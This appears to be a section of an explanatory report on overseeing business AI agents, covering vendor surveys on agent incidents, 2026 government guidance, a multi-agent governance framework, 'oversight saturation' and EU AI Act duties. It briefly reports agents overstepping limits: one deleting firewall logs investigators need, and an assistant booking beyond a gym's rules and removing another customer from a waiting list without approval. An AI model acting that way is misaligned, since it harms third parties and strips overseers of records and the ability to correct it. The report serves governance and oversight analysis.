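Such results vary between surveys. Economist Enterprise (2026) surveyed more than 800 people, with support from the data security company Rubrik, and reported that 98% of organisations had experienced a "disruptive agent-related incident". *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) reports a result from Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI, about agents that affected firms or their customers. "Gone rogue" could describe anything from a wrong discount to a deleted database, so neither result should be compared with EMA's.

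EMA's questions about companies' current controls are more informative, because a respondent can check the answers.

| Control | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Lacked a reliable list of their agents | 47% |
| Could not easily produce a full record of one agent's last 30 days | 46% |
| Checked an agent's authorisation at the moment it acted | 34% |
| Gave agents only the access they needed | 33% |
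| Could detect and contain an out-of-scope action automatically within minutes | 32% |

Yet 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. They included many of the two-thirds that didn't limit access to what was necessary and, according to Cequence, relied on broad standing permissions instead. EMA also found that 30% of agent trials had been paused indefinitely or ended, and that many of the agents involved still had their logins and access to live systems, which an expiry date would have removed.

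Ownership is often unclear too. Palmer (2026), in *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*, reports a survey of 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff by Splunk, a Cisco-owned maker of monitoring software. In it, 38% said their organisation had not clearly defined who owns and is accountable for monitoring AI. The survey also found that 42% named a different team's responsibility for AI as their main difficulty in monitoring it, but this is weaker evidence of a gap because it implies that some team is responsible. Both questions were about AI in general, not only agents.

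In an earlier Dataiku survey with a more direct question about control, only 23% of UK chief information officers believed they could effectively manage all their organisation's agents in real time (Milburn, 2026, *UK CIOs grapple with AI Agent control*). The Harris Poll conducted the survey between December 2025 and January 2026, and IT Brief New Zealand puts the UK sample at 75 people from large organisations. With so few respondents, chance alone could move the result by about ten percentage points either way.

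All of these sponsors sell products that address the problems their surveys found, so they have a reason to ask questions that produce alarming percentages. The answers may still be accurate.

### What governments advised in 2026

In the May guidance, the agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, never giving them broad access, and expanding their powers in stages. They also suggest that a company first consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive process instead of giving it to an agent.

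People, not the agent, should decide in advance which actions need approval. The agencies want a person to approve any action that has a high impact or is hard to reverse, and any request to delete logs. In one of their examples, an employee asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent has permission to do both, so it deletes the records that an investigator would need.

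This advice comes from established security practice, and the agencies give no measurements of how much each step reduces harm. They also leave companies to judge what counts as low risk. The wholesaler might reasonably count a £200 order for napkins as low risk, but not a £5,000 order with no right of return.

Reid and colleagues' framework, which the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department in August, deals specifically with groups of agents. It sorts them into three tiers by how much common control there is:

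- Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent.
- Under federated governance, several organisations' agents interact under rules that all of them have accepted.
- In open environments, agents meet with no central authority, and each organisation has to verify whatever the others' agents tell it.

The wholesaler's four agents belong to the first tier, but only while people answer the e-mails at the other end. Once a supplier uses an agent to negotiate, the wholesaler can't inspect, test or shut down that agent. The wholesaler also can't cancel a confirmed order without the supplier's consent.

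An incident that month had a similar cause. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cites a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and couldn't undo it. A gym's own register would not list a customer's assistant, so the booking system has to enforce the gym's rules.

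Reid and colleagues call it oversight saturation when agents act faster and in greater numbers than their overseers can follow. Scrutiny then becomes superficial, for reasons that studies of reviewers have shown, and it can stay that way for a long time before a serious failure gets through.

One suggested control is to set a maximum review load for each person and treat it as a limit on the agents. The company tracks how long requests wait, how quickly people approve them and how many planted errors they catch. If the load exceeds the limit, the company must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Suppose the operations manager can do 12 careful reviews a day and the agents start requesting 20. The software could pause the pricing agent, since yesterday's prices are usually good enough for another day, and keep the purchasing agent running.

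This differs from ordinary practice, in which agents work at their own speed and reviewers try to keep up. It also makes the cost of oversight visible, because a company that wants more from its agents has to pay people to do more reviewing. But the framework lists possible controls without ranking them, and it is based on published research and conversations with companies, so the review limit still needs testing in practice.

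### Legal duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires providers, who develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. Under Article 26, a company that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the system logs it controls for at least six months.

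Most business agents probably fall outside these duties. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that most agents are AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily high-risk ones. A system is generally high-risk if certain EU product laws cover it, or if its intended use falls within one of the eight areas in the Act's Annex III. These areas include employment, education and credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

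The EU AI Act lists screening job applicants and deciding whom to promote or dismiss as high-risk uses, so an agent like Luna, the shop manager in San Francisco, would probably be high-risk in Europe. Ordering cups or changing their price is not on the list. The Act can also apply to companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output in the EU.

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed their start date for Annex III uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The new date for AI in regulated products such as machinery, toys and lifts is 2 August 2028, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*.

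Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's approach to oversight suits agents poorly even where it applies. Lawmakers drafted the Act before agents were widely used, and assumed that a system's boundaries are clear when a company starts using it and that its risks stay fairly stable. An agent that gains a new tool, or starts receiving requests from another agent, may soon do things nobody assessed.

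### Whether naming a responsible person helps

The guidance and the framework both call for companies to make particular people responsible for their agents. Sceptics can object that naming someone in a register changes little. If the wholesaler's four agents make 160 decisions a day and the operations manager can review 12 of them carefully, the manager answers for 148 that nobody has examined. The entry then mainly identifies someone to blame, and directors may believe they have oversight when they don't.

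Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a person has no meaningful control if the evidence is wrong or arrives after the action has taken effect. They examined 63 public papers, manuals and similar documents about agents to see which controls a reader could find. Records of agents' actions were clearly visible in 37, but the points at which someone could intervene were clear in only six, and ways to recover from a mistake in two. Companies may have controls that they don't publish, so these counts don't show how agents work in practice. They do suggest that developers think more about recording actions than about interrupting them, or at least write about it more.

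Holding people responsible for an agent's actions gives them a reason to demand limits on it. Blycha and colleagues argue that a responsible director could not authorise an agent without measures that restrict its authority and let the company revoke it, because companies have already published cases of agents taking harmful actions that nobody could undo. Blycha and colleagues have a stake in this argument because they are proposing their own legal register, but the incentive is plausible at every level of a company. An operations manager who has to explain a bad purchase to the owners will probably ask for a lower spending cap, a shorter supplier list and a working way to stop the agent.

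Naming a manager as responsible for an agent assumes that the manager can refuse to sign for its limits. If the company sets those limits and the manager only signs for them, the manager takes on blame without gaining any control. The company may also still be liable to outsiders. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements to a customer.

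Little direct evidence shows whether companies with named owners have fewer failures, so the case for naming them rests on incentives. That case is strongest when the owner can lower an agent's limits or suspend it without asking anyone, and has working hours set aside for the job. At the wholesaler, the operations manager could refuse to renew the purchasing agent in March unless the company provides those hours or cuts the weekly cap to a sum it can afford to lose.
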